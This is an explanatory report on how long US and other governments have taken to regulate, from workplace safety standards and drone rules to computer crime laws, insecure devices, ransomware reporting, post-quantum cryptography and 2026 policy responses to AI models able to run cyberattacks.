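An agency can write a binding rule only if Congress has given it the power. Sometimes a statute orders a particular rule by a particular date. Other statutes give a general power, such as that of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to set safety standards for workplaces, and leave the agency to decide when to use it. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes the steps that follow:

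1. Officials identify a problem, gather information and get their managers' approval to start. Some agencies publish an advance notice at this point, asking for the public's views before there is a draft.
2. Economists, lawyers and technical specialists draft the rule, along with analyses of its costs, its paperwork and its effects on small organisations.
3. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the draft if it is significant, for example because it would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. OIRA generally has 90 days.
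4. The agency publishes the proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and invites comments.
5. The agency revises the rule, answers the comments, sends the result back to OIRA if it is significant, and publishes the final rule.
6. The rule takes effect on a date set in its text, though people may have longer to comply with some parts. Opponents can ask a court to strike it down.

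The *Federal Register* records the dates of the proposal and the final rule, but the start of work on a rule is much harder to date. Officials told GAO that staff sometimes work on a subject for years before a rulemaking formally begins.

OSHA's procedure shows why writing a rule can take so long. As GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) explains, courts require OSHA to show, industry by industry, that a standard is technically feasible and that employers can afford to meet it. OSHA's staff and contractors visit worksites to gather this evidence, but only with the employer's permission. A survey takes at least a year to develop and get through the budget office. If the standard would cost many small businesses a lot, OSHA must also consult a panel of them, which takes several months. After publishing the proposal, it holds public hearings where interested parties may cross-examine witnesses.

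### How long rules have taken

GAO measured how long OSHA took to issue each of the 58 significant standards it completed from 1981 to 2010, counting from the first public notice that OSHA was working on the standard. The average was 93 months, or seven years and nine months. Of those, 39 months came after the proposal, so more than half the time passed before the public saw a draft.

Individual standards took from 15 months to 19 years. The slowest was a standard for scaffolds on building sites, which OSHA began in 1977 and finished in 1996. The fastest was a 1989 update of the limits on workers' exposure to hazardous substances. A court later struck down the entire update.

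Standards that OSHA finished in the 1980s took an average of 70 months, compared with 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s. GAO saw no clear trend. The improvement after 2000 is doubtful because the sample leaves out unfinished standards. At the time of the study, OSHA was still working on standards for silica dust, begun in 1997, and beryllium, begun in 2000. The silica standard took more than 19 years, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), a press release from an American consumer group.

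Deadlines seem to speed up rulemaking. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and these averaged 55 months, which implies an average of about 100 months for the other 49. The deadlines may not explain the whole difference, because Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps, such as public comment. Congress may also be more willing to set a date when the solution is already fairly clear.

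GAO's 2009 study covers more agencies but far fewer rules. It selected 16 major or otherwise significant rules at random from those that four agencies had issued between January 2006 and May 2008. On average they took just over four years, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. The agencies differed a lot:

- just over one year for the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose rules did not then go through OIRA;
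- just over three years for the Department of Transportation;
- five and a half years for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA);
- seven years for the Food and Drug Administration.

Each of these averages comes from only four rules, and GAO warns that the sample is not representative. A rule's size and complexity did not explain most of the variation, since some minor rules took as long as major ones.

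Public Citizen used a much larger source, more than 20 years of the government's twice-yearly agenda of planned rules. It found that economically significant rules, roughly those above the $100 million threshold, took 2.4 years on average. Those finished in 2015 took 3.4 years, and those finished in the first half of 2016 took 3.8. Rules with an advance notice took 4.4 years, twice as long as those without one.

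Public Citizen blames the number of steps, but other explanations are possible. Agencies tend to publish an advance notice when they know little about a subject or expect a fight, and those rules would probably be slow anyway. The notice also records early work that would otherwise go unseen, so the measured period may start sooner. The record years, 2015 and 2016, came at the end of a presidency, when agencies hurry to finish what they have started. If they finish many old rules at once, the average age of finished rules rises even though the agencies are working faster.

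### Does added procedure cause the delay?

Many American legal scholars believe that rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that the courts, the White House and Congress have added so many requirements that agencies take too long to write rules or avoid writing them at all. Thomas McGarity set out this ossification thesis in a 1992 article. The courts contribute mainly through "hard look" review, in which judges may reject a rule unless the agency has explained its reasoning in great detail. In this debate, one scholar has proposed abolishing court review of rules altogether.

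Yackee and Yackee tested the thesis on the Department of the Interior, which manages federal land and wildlife. They collected the rules it put out for public comment from 1950 to 1990 and compared the years before and after the end of 1975. If procedure had ossified the department, it should have issued fewer rules after 1975, abandoned more proposals and taken longer to finish the rest.

This mostly did not happen. The department's yearly output of rules rose by more than half. It finished nearly 89% of its proposals in the earlier period and nearly 88% in the later one. It issued most rules within a year of proposing them, and the average time changed only a little. Output seemed to follow what Congress wanted. The wildlife agency's rulemaking, for example, grew by over 170%, mainly because the Endangered Species Act of 1973 gave it species to list.

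Other studies reach similar conclusions. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) covered all active federal agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements may even speed rules up, although the effect may fade or reverse as a proposal ages. A 1992 study of 150 EPA rules by Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong found hardly any link between White House review and how long the rules took, according to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012). William Jordan examined 61 cases from 1985 to 1995 in which an appeals court had sent a rule back to the agency. He found that the agency failed to save its policy in only five.

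Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replies that most of the Interior Department's 2,718 rules were uncontroversial, and nobody expects those to be slow. The ossification thesis is about high-stakes rules, of which the whole government issues only about 100 a year. Pierce also objects that Yackee and Yackee timed the rules only from the proposal onwards. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters timed 90 EPA rules from the beginning, and found an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half after it. Courts may reject a final rule that departs too far from the proposal, so an agency has to do most of its work before it publishes the proposal.

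Pierce applies the EPA ratio to the Interior Department and estimates that most of its rules took six to eight years in total, which seems too long. Pierce assumes two years between proposal and final rule, but most of the rules took less than one. Starting from one year, the same ratio gives a total of three years and eight months. The ratio also comes from standards for toxic air pollution, which probably need more preparation than a routine rule about a wildlife refuge.

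| Study | Sample | Start to final rule | Proposal to final rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAO, workplace standards | 58 OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | 7 years 9 months | 3 years 3 months |
| GAO, several agencies | 16 rules, 2006–08 | just over 4 years | about 6 months to nearly 5 years |
| Wagner, Barnes and Peters | 90 EPA rules | about 5 years 6 months | 1 year 6 months |
| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules, over 20 years of data | 2 years 5 months | – |
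| Yackee and Yackee | 2,718 Interior rules, 1950–90 | – | mostly under 1 year |

The two sides are largely describing different kinds of rules. Routine rules do not seem to have slowed down much, while high-stakes rules often take several years. It is still unclear whether procedure is the reason because, as Pierce concedes, nobody has systematically timed a large sample of high-stakes rules from start to finish. OSHA's record doesn't settle the question either. Congress added requirements in 1980, 1996 and 2000, yet the average time OSHA took, counting only the standards it finished, rose in the 1990s and then fell.

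The delay caused by White House review is hard to measure because only the formal review leaves any data. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) lists three ways White House review can add time: OIRA may get involved informally before the rulemaking begins, the agency may work more slowly to prepare its defence, and the formal review itself takes time.

A new technology is likely to need one of the slower kinds of rule, because officials know little about it and companies have a lot at stake. Regulators have gone through the rulemaking process several times for drones, with very different results.

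### Rules for small drones

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, regulates American airspace. In 1981 it published voluntary advice for people who flew model aircraft. In February 2007 it announced that hobbyists could keep following that advice, but that anyone flying an unmanned aircraft for business needed its specific approval. In April 2008 it set up a committee to recommend rules for small drones.

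Congress then passed the FAA Modernization and Reform Act, which became law on 14 February 2012 and required the agency to integrate civil drones safely into the national airspace by 30 September 2015. The act also barred the agency from making new rules for model aircraft that people flew purely as a hobby, provided they followed certain safety conditions.

The FAA proposed a rule for small commercial drones on 23 February 2015 and published the final version, known as Part 107, on 28 June 2016. It took effect on 29 August. Part 107 let anyone with a drone pilot's certificate fly a drone of less than 55 pounds for business, by day, within sight and generally no higher than 400 feet.

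The proposal came three years after the act, the final rule followed 16 months later, and the rule took effect two months after that, for a total of four and a half years. If the count starts with the 2008 committee, the stage before the proposal lasted almost seven years. As with the OSHA standards, most of the time passed before there was a public draft. Part 107 came 11 months after the deadline and did only part of what Congress had asked, because it left out larger drones and routine flights beyond the pilot's sight.

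The FAA moved much faster when it skipped taking comments before issuing a rule. In October 2015, as Christmas sales approached, the government announced that hobbyists would have to register their drones. The agency used an exception for urgent rules, and registration took effect on 21 December, nine weeks after the announcement. In May 2017 a federal appeals court struck the rule down for hobbyists, because the 2012 act had barred new rules on model aircraft. Congress restored it that December.

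Remote ID, which requires drones to broadcast their identity and location, went through the usual steps. Congress asked for standards in July 2016, the FAA proposed a rule in December 2019, and the final rule took effect in April 2021. Pilots had until 16 September 2023 to comply, and the FAA delayed full enforcement for another six months. A dataset that dated Remote ID to 2021 would therefore understate the lag by more than two years.

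### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

Delivering parcels or inspecting a long pipeline usually means flying a drone farther than its pilot can see. Under Part 107, this requires a waiver, which the FAA grants case by case. Part 108, the rule that would make such flights routine, has missed four deadlines.

| Deadline | Source | Task | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 September 2024 | FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 | Propose the rule | FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 |
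| 6 July 2025 | Presidential order of 6 June 2025 | Propose the rule | One month late |
| 1 February 2026 | The same order | Issue the final rule | Missed |
| 7 December 2026 | FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 | Issue the final rule | Missed |

The FAA sent the final rule to OIRA on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under review on the morning of 8 December, the day after Congress's deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). By then the review had lasted 151 days, 61 more than the usual limit, although OIRA can get extensions.

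The December deadline was later than Congress had intended. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the 2024 act gave the agency four months to propose a rule and another 16 months from publication to finish it. If the FAA had proposed the rule on time, the final version would have been due in January 2026. Because the agency published the proposal nearly 11 months late, the final deadline also moved back by nearly 11 months. Measuring only how far the agency overran the December deadline would leave out this earlier delay.

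The sixteen-month allowance had some basis, since Part 107 took that long from proposal to final rule. But in 2009 transport officials told GAO that they typically needed about a year and a half after the comment period ended to issue a final rule. Comments on Part 108 first closed in October 2025, so by that estimate the final rule would be issued around April 2027.

Part 108 is also more contentious than Part 107, because it affects crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically would have to give way to drones, with exceptions that include aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wants to keep the existing principle, under which the more manoeuvrable aircraft gives way, and to require drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. In January 2026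 the FAA reopened comments on these provisions. The GAO later reported gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

Drone companies want the rule as soon as possible. On the day of the deadline, their trade association, the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, asked the administration to publish it. Ryan quotes a vice president of the association as saying that operators had "built their plans around it".

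### Regulatory lag for hobbyists, regulatory delay for businesses

The regulatory lag for drones could be measured from several start dates. American forces were flying reconnaissance drones over China by August 1964 and Predator drones over Bosnia by July 1995. The first cheap consumer model to sell widely was probably the AR.Drone, which the French company Parrot launched in the United States in September 2010 for $299.

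| Start date | Registration (Dec 2015) | Part 107 (Aug 2016) | Remote ID for pilots (Sept 2023) | Part 108 (not yet issued) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance drones over China, Aug 1964 | 51 years | 52 years | 59 years | over 62 years |
| Predators over Bosnia, Jul 1995 | 20 years | 21 years | 28 years | over 31 years |
| AR.Drone on sale, Sept 2010 | 5 years 3 months | 5 years 11 months | 13 years | over 16 years |
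| The 2012 act, Feb 2012 | 3 years 10 months | 4 years 6 months | 11 years 7 months | over 14 years |

Counting from the military dates is a poor way to measure how quickly the FAA acts, because for most of those decades hardly any civilian could buy a comparable machine. The 2012 act was an instruction from Congress, not a new capability, so counting from it measures how long the agency took to carry out that instruction. This is useful for studying rulemaking but leaves out the time before Congress acted.

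The AR.Drone's release is the best of these start dates for a question about ordinary users, although the product was closer to a toy than a working tool. If the FAA's 2007 announcement is T1, the recognition lag is minus three years and seven months. The response lag to Part 107 is nine years and six months, which gives the table's total of five years and 11 months. Officials knew drones were coming well before shops sold them, so earlier warning would not have shortened the wait.

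For businesses, however, Part 107 was a permission that arrived late, whereas the total counts it as a late restriction. Suppose that in 2011 two neighbours each bought an AR.Drone, one to photograph houses for an estate agent and the other for fun. The photographer needed the FAA's approval and had almost no chance of getting it, while the hobbyist could fly without it. The photographer faced regulatory delay, the wait for a permission that the law requires, while people who worried about the hobbyist's drone faced regulatory lag.

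For businesses, the delay lasted until Part 107, unless they got one of the exemptions the FAA began granting in September 2014 under the 2012 act. Part 107's conditions, such as the pilot's certificate and the height limit, were looser than the near-total ban before it. For hobbyists, the delay ended in 2015 if a duty to register is enough, or in 2023 with Remote ID if the concern is that the police couldn't tell who was flying.

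A long-standing federal rule against flying an aircraft carelessly or recklessly complicates even that. The FAA tried to use it to fine a drone pilot, Raphael Pirker, $10,000 for a flight over the University of Virginia in 2011. A judge dismissed the case in March 2014, holding that the rules for aircraft did not cover model aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears such appeals, overturned that decision in November. In hindsight, one enforceable duty had applied since the day the AR.Drone went on sale, but for the first four years neither pilots nor the FAA could be sure of it.

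Part 108, too, mostly permits flights rather than restricting them. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) argues that it could open up routine flights for emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics, and industry officials in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* call it only a starting point for flying at commercial scale. Companies lose business while they wait, but people on the ground remain protected because the law still forbids most of these flights. Recording Part 108 in a dataset as a lag of more than 16 years would make the government look slow to restrict drones, when it has mostly been slow to allow them.

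The right-of-way provision is different because it would impose a new duty on people who are not asking for permission. Under the current rule, a private pilot who does not broadcast a position can expect drones to keep clear. Under the proposal, that pilot would sometimes have to keep clear of the drone. The longer OIRA holds the rule, the longer the pilot keeps the current protection.

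## How long did governments take to respond to computer attacks?

Attackers don't wait for government approval, so computer attacks produce regulatory lag but little of the regulatory delay that held up commercial drones. Governments can punish attackers, require manufacturers to sell safer products, or require organisations to defend themselves and report attacks.

### Laws against break-ins

In the 1960s, American telephone exchanges sent instructions to each other as audible tones, on the same line that carried the conversation. Anyone who played the right tones could control the exchange and call for free. The telephone company's engineers had published the frequencies in a technical journal, and in 1961 the company found its first "blue box", a homemade device for playing them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act became law on 16 October 1986, a lag of 25 years counting from the discovery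 of that first blue box.

Blue boxes are a poor match for the 1986 act, which was about access to computers. People used the boxes to steal telephone service, and prosecutors in the 1970s used a 1952 law against fraud by wire to pursue phone hackers. One of the earliest documented computer break-ins over a telephone line dates from January 1971, when a programmer at a Californian computing company dialled into a rival's machine and copied a program. Counting from then, the lag is 15 years and nine months.

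Recognising the problem took about a third of the total delay. GAO reported on computer crime in federal programmes in April 1976, and a senator introduced a bill the next year, but Congress had still passed nothing by the summer of 1983, when news broke that the 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee, had entered dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Prosecutors had so few applicable laws that two of the group pleaded guilty to making harassing telephone calls. Congress passed a first, narrow computer crime law in October 1984, about 14 months after the news broke.

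The 1984 law protected government computers, classified information and financial records. The 1986 act also covered other private computers, but most of them only if the offence involved machines in more than one state. It probably still would not have covered the 1971 break-in, since both companies were in California. Congress removed that limit in October 1996. The lag for federal law is therefore 13 years and nine months, 15 years and nine months, or 25 years and nine months, depending on how much of the problem the law has to cover.

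Enforcement took longer still. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program that disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. A jury convicted him in January 1990, three years and three months after the 1986 act became law. His was the first jury conviction under the act, though a judge had convicted a teenager, Herbert Zinn, the year before. The act had been law for two years before Morris committed his crime, so only the last 14 months of the three-year gap measure how long it took to convict him.

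The first large raids came in May 1990, when about 150 Secret Service agents searched homes and offices in more than a dozen cities as part of Operation Sundevil. They seized around 40 computers and 23,000 disks but made only a few arrests. The operation was mainly about stolen credit-card and telephone-card numbers, which a different law covered, so it is a weak end date for measuring the delay with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

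Britain prosecuted hackers before it had a law against hacking. Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold got into Prince Philip's electronic mailbox, and in 1986 a jury convicted them of forgery. The House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed in April 1988 that entering someone else's password was not forgery. Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990, and it took effect that August, 19 years and seven months after the Californian break-in. The Scottish Law Commission, an official body that proposes legal reforms, had consulted on computer crime in 1986. If that is T1, most of the British lag came before recognition. Sweden had made unauthorised access to computer records a crime in 1973.

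### Insecure devices after Mirai

Laws against breaking into computers do not require anyone to make computers more secure. In 2016 a program called Mirai searched the internet for cameras, routers and video recorders and tried about 60 common factory passwords on each. It took over hundreds of thousands of devices, which its operators used to flood websites with traffic. On 20 September they knocked the security journalist Brian Krebs's site offline. On 21 October a Mirai attack on Dyn, a company that directs internet traffic, made Twitter, Netflix and other services unreachable for many Americans.

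The old law caught up with Mirai's creators fairly quickly. Three young men pleaded guilty under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in December 2017, 15 months after the attack on Krebs. But shops went on selling devices with shared passwords, and rules for manufacturers took much longer:

- California's law took effect on 1 January 2020, a lag of three years and four months. It requires "reasonable" security features, such as a different password for each device or a prompt that makes the buyer choose one.
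- Britain's regime took effect on 29 April 2024, after seven years and seven months. It bans shared default passwords, and manufacturers must say how to report flaws and how long they will supply security updates.
- The main duties of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act are due to apply on 11 December 2027, after 11 years and three months.

Mirai caused a well-known harm in September 2016, but the capability is older. In March 2013 an anonymous researcher revealed that they had taken over about 420,000 devices, mostly by trying blank or default passwords. Counting from then adds three and a half years to every lag, so California is still four years and three months ahead of Britain. However, the ratio of the EU's lag to California's falls from more than three to about two. Comparisons between governments should therefore give the difference in years, which doesn't depend on T0 as long as every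 government has the same one.

The three laws also differ in length and scope. California's is a few paragraphs long and leaves "reasonable" largely undefined. The Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly all hardware and software that connects to a device or network, and it requires manufacturers to assess risks, fix flaws for years after the sale and document all of this. Its duty to report actively exploited flaws started earlier, on 11 September 2026. The EU had also used an older law on radio equipment to impose security requirements on internet-connected wireless devices from 1 August 2025. The August 2025 date is the better T2 for readers interested mainly in cameras and routers, and it shortens the EU's lag to eight years and 11 months.

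Officials noticed the problem early. Six weeks after the attack on Krebs, Britain set a goal in its national cyber security strategy of making most new online products "secure by default" by 2021. A California senator introduced the state's bill in February 2017, and the European Commission proposed voluntary security certificates that September. Britain published a voluntary code of practice in October 2018 before it legislated. In December 2020, the US Congress passed an act that applies only to devices bought by federal agencies, an approach similar to the purchasing conditions for synthetic DNA.

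### Three weeks for pipelines, five years for everyone else

On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast, discovered ransomware in its office systems. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. The company shut the pipeline for five days, and drivers queued for petrol across the south-east.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security checks, also oversees the security of pipelines. It issued a directive on 27 May that took effect the next day, three weeks after the attack. Operators of critical pipelines had to report attacks within 12 hours to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that defends American networks. They also had to name a security coordinator whom officials could reach at any hour. A statute lets TSA issue urgent security directives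 without first publishing a draft and taking comments.

TSA responded three weeks after this attack, but 15 months after CISA warned in February 2020 that ransomware had forced a natural gas company to shut a pipeline for two days. TSA had held its emergency power since 2001 but had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines until this response.

Acting quickly also had drawbacks. In July 2021 TSA issued a second directive with detailed technical requirements, and operators complained that many did not suit the equipment that runs pipelines. A year later TSA rewrote the directive to set goals and let operators choose how to meet them. The directives also expire unless TSA renews them, and TSA did not propose a permanent rule until November 2024.

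Congress used ordinary legislation to create a similar duty for other industries. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act responded to concerns after the Colonial Pipeline attack and SolarWinds, an espionage campaign discovered in December 2020, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The act became law on 15 March 2022, ten months after the pipeline attack. Organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health care will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once CISA has written the detailed rule.

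The act gave CISA two years to propose the rule and another 18 months to finish it (*CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). CISA published the proposal about three weeks late, in April 2024, and then missed the October 2025 deadline to finish the rule. It planned more public meetings in early 2026 but had to cancel them when its parent department's funding lapsed. Davis Wright Tremaine expected this to delay the rule further (*CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules*, 2026). By July, CISA was aiming to finish the rule by September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026).

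CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that it was still pending on 10 November, five and a half years after the pipeline attack. Until the rule takes effect, the 2022 act does not require any company to report incidents to CISA.

The two duties are similar, so the difference in speed comes mostly from procedure and scope. TSA's first directive applied to about a hundred pipeline operators, while CISA estimated that its proposal would cover more than 300,000 organisations. Mascellino notes that many commenters wanted a narrower scope, less burden and closer alignment with other federal reporting rules. Issuing a directive in three weeks would not have resolved these disagreements.

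Agencies can't save time by reinterpreting existing rules unless a statute clearly allows it. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to inspections of public water systems this way. Three states and two water industry associations challenged the change, a federal appeals court suspended it in July, and the agency withdrew it in October.

### Encryption and quantum computers

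Governments have prepared for one kind of computer attack before anyone could carry it out. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers. Nobody has yet announced one large enough to do this, so the capability has no T0.

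The American response began about two decades after Shor's paper. In August 2015 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American military ones, announced that it would move to encryption that resists quantum computers. NIST asked cryptographers for candidate schemes in December 2016, accepted 69 and published the first three standards on 13 August 2024.

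NIST's process was slow partly because it gave outsiders time to attack the candidate schemes. In February 2022 a researcher showed how to break one finalist, Rainbow, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer two other researchers broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. Neither attack needed a quantum computer. A government that had hurried to choose a scheme in 2018 could easily have required one of these two.

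If the first capable machine arrives in 2035, the standards will have come 11 years ahead of it. This doesn't mean that they came in time, because a standard protects nobody until organisations install it, and attackers can save encrypted messages to read later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the condition as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the old encryption, and *z* the years until a capable quantum computer exists. Some data will be exposed if

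*x* + *y* > *z*

In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to finish the replacement by 2035, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). An agency that takes until 2035 has a *y* of nine years. If its records must stay secret for ten years, they are safe only if *z*, the time until a quantum computer can break the old encryption, is at least 19 years. A quantum computer built in 2040 would therefore expose some of them, even though it came five years after the deadline.

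### The lattice results of November 2026

Two of NIST's three standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions where certain points are very hard to find. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published mathematical results about lattices, including a new quantum attack on some of these search problems.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, responded the same day with its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Several of its members had had the results since 16 November. The attack takes roughly *n* raised to the power poly(*k*) × log *n* steps, where *n* is the size of each structured block in the lattice, *k* is the number of blocks and poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. For a fixed *k*, this grows far more slowly with *n* than cryptographers had expected of any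 attack. But the two standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by raising *k*, which makes the exponent larger. The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the weakest version of either standard, so the older attacks are still better, though they are also too slow to be practical.

The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon but advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far less effort. Ryan (2026) agreed on 1 December that the results do not break lattice cryptography, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, an explainer from the security firm Trail of Bits. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards.

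The panel is not a public body, so NIST's statement is the better T1 and the recognition lag is three days. Matishak and Martin report that Anthropic had shared the results with officials before publishing them, so NIST may have had longer than three days to study them.

Outsiders can't calculate the lag for a second set of discoveries without knowing when a company made the first of them. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some encryption now in use, but that these did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies didn't name the affected systems. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption, a month before its own 1 January deadline.

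Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, separates these private findings from the published lattice work and collects what experts have inferred about them. One expert, Filippo Valsorda, thinks the findings may include an attack on widely used elliptic-curve encryption that needs no quantum computer. If so, the work governments began in 2015 to prepare for quantum computers will also have supplied the replacement needed for a threat they had not planned for.

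Soghoian also cites a 6 December Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography. The agency has reportedly proposed that any future work require security clearances and that it see the findings first. This would be a very fast response, but it counts as a binding rule only if the companies could not legally have refused.

### AI models that can carry out attacks

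The possible capability dates for AI-run attacks in 2026 span most of the year. The earliest is 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. This date suits the first American responses because Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes the president's 2 June order as an attempt to strengthen the country's defences against what such models had revealed. The recognition lag from the announcement to the order is 56 days. The White House had a broader order ready on 21 May, day 44, but Trump put off signing it, reportedly after calls from technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

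The final order asked less of AI companies than earlier drafts, which had sought access to new models 90 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The signed version reduced this to up to 30 days. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes this access voluntary and rules out using that part of the order to create a licensing requirement. The order gave officials until 1 August to design the arrangement and a classified test for deciding which models it should cover.

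Federal agencies, by contrast, received binding instructions. The order gave CISA 30 days to issue directives on defending the agencies' systems, and CISA did so in eight. Its directive of 10 June ranks security flaws by four criteria, according to The Record: whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are known to be exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. If a flaw meets all four, the agency must fix it within three days and check whether anyone has already broken in.

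CyberScoop reports that the directive cites how AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. Agencies had to start updating their policies immediately but had 180 days to meet the repair deadlines. T2 is therefore 7 December 2026, 244 days after the Mythos announcement. The directive does not bind companies, hospitals or state governments.

The June order also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under statutes that include the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the 1952 wire-fraud law. Such break-ins were therefore already a crime before AI could carry them out, so the lag for that part of the problem is about −39 years. But those statutes punish people after an intrusion and do not require developers to test a model before releasing it.

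### The lags side by side

The table gives delays in calendar months, except where both dates are in 2026. The delays for devices and ransomware start from a famous attack, so they would be longer if measured from the first demonstration.

| Case | T0 | T1 | T2 | Recognition lag | Response lag | Total lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break-ins, US | Jan 1971 | Apr 1976 | Oct 1986 | 5 years 3 months | 10 years 6 months | 15 years 9 months |
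| Break-ins, Britain | Jan 1971 | 1986 | Aug 1990 | about 15 years | about 4 years | 19 years 7 months |
| Insecure devices, California | Sept 2016 | Feb 2017 | Jan 2020 | 5 months | 2 years 11 months | 3 years 4 months |
| Insecure devices, Britain | Sept 2016 | Nov 2016 | Apr 2024 | 2 months | 7 years 5 months | 7 years 7 months |
| Insecure devices, EU, main duties | Sept 2016 | Sept 2017 | Dec 2027 (scheduled) | 1 year | 10 years 3 months | 11 years 3 months |
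| Ransomware, US pipelines | May 2021 | Feb 2020 | May 2021 | −15 months | 15 months | 3 weeks |
| Ransomware, other US critical infrastructure | May 2021 | Feb 2020 | None by Nov 2026 | −15 months | over 6½ years so far | 5½ years so far |
| Quantum attacks, key US federal systems | None yet | Aug 2015 | 2030 (scheduled) | Negative | about 15 years | Unknown |
| AI-run attacks, US federal agencies' systems | 7 Apr 2026 | 2 June 2026 | 7 Dec 2026 | 56 days | 188 days | 244 days |
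| AI-run attacks, US federal rules for developers | 7 Apr 2026 | 2 June 2026 | None yet | 56 days | 6 months so far | 8 months so far |

The two shortest completed lags are probably short because TSA and CISA were using powers they already had over organisations they already supervised. Agencies in that position could act within weeks or months, while Congress, Parliament and the EU needed years to extend similar duties to manufacturers and private companies. The two lags are also among the most recent, but that is weak evidence that governments are getting faster, because the rule for other critical infrastructure and the EU's device law belong to the same years and both are slow.

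## What have attempts to measure the lag found?

Few people have tried to estimate regulatory lag for several technologies at once. Their estimates range from ten months to more than twenty years, largely because they chose different events to mark the start and end of the lag.

### Informal estimates from 2013

In notes from June 2013, Gwern measured the lag in three cases, counting from when a technology became feasible to the first rules that reacted to it. For computer hacking, Gwern put the lag at about two decades, from the telephone hackers of the 1960s to the American computer crime laws of the mid-1980s.

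For self-driving cars, Gwern measured the lag from 2005, when several driverless vehicles completed a desert race run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Nevada passed the first law on such cars in 2011, about six years later. The lag would be less than a year if measured from autumn 2010, when Google announced that it had been testing cars on public roads.

It isn't clear that Nevada's law ended a lag. Google lobbied for it, and the economist Tyler Cowen wrote at the time that driverless cars were illegal in all 50 states because so many laws assume a human driver. If he was right, the law ended a regulatory delay. But Ryan Calo, a legal scholar at Stanford, argued that no specific law banned the cars, and Google had already driven them more than 100,000 miles. If Calo was right, other road users waited six years for a rule. They still got little, because the law mainly required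 the state's motor vehicle department to write standards for testing and insurance, and didn't settle who would pay after a crash.

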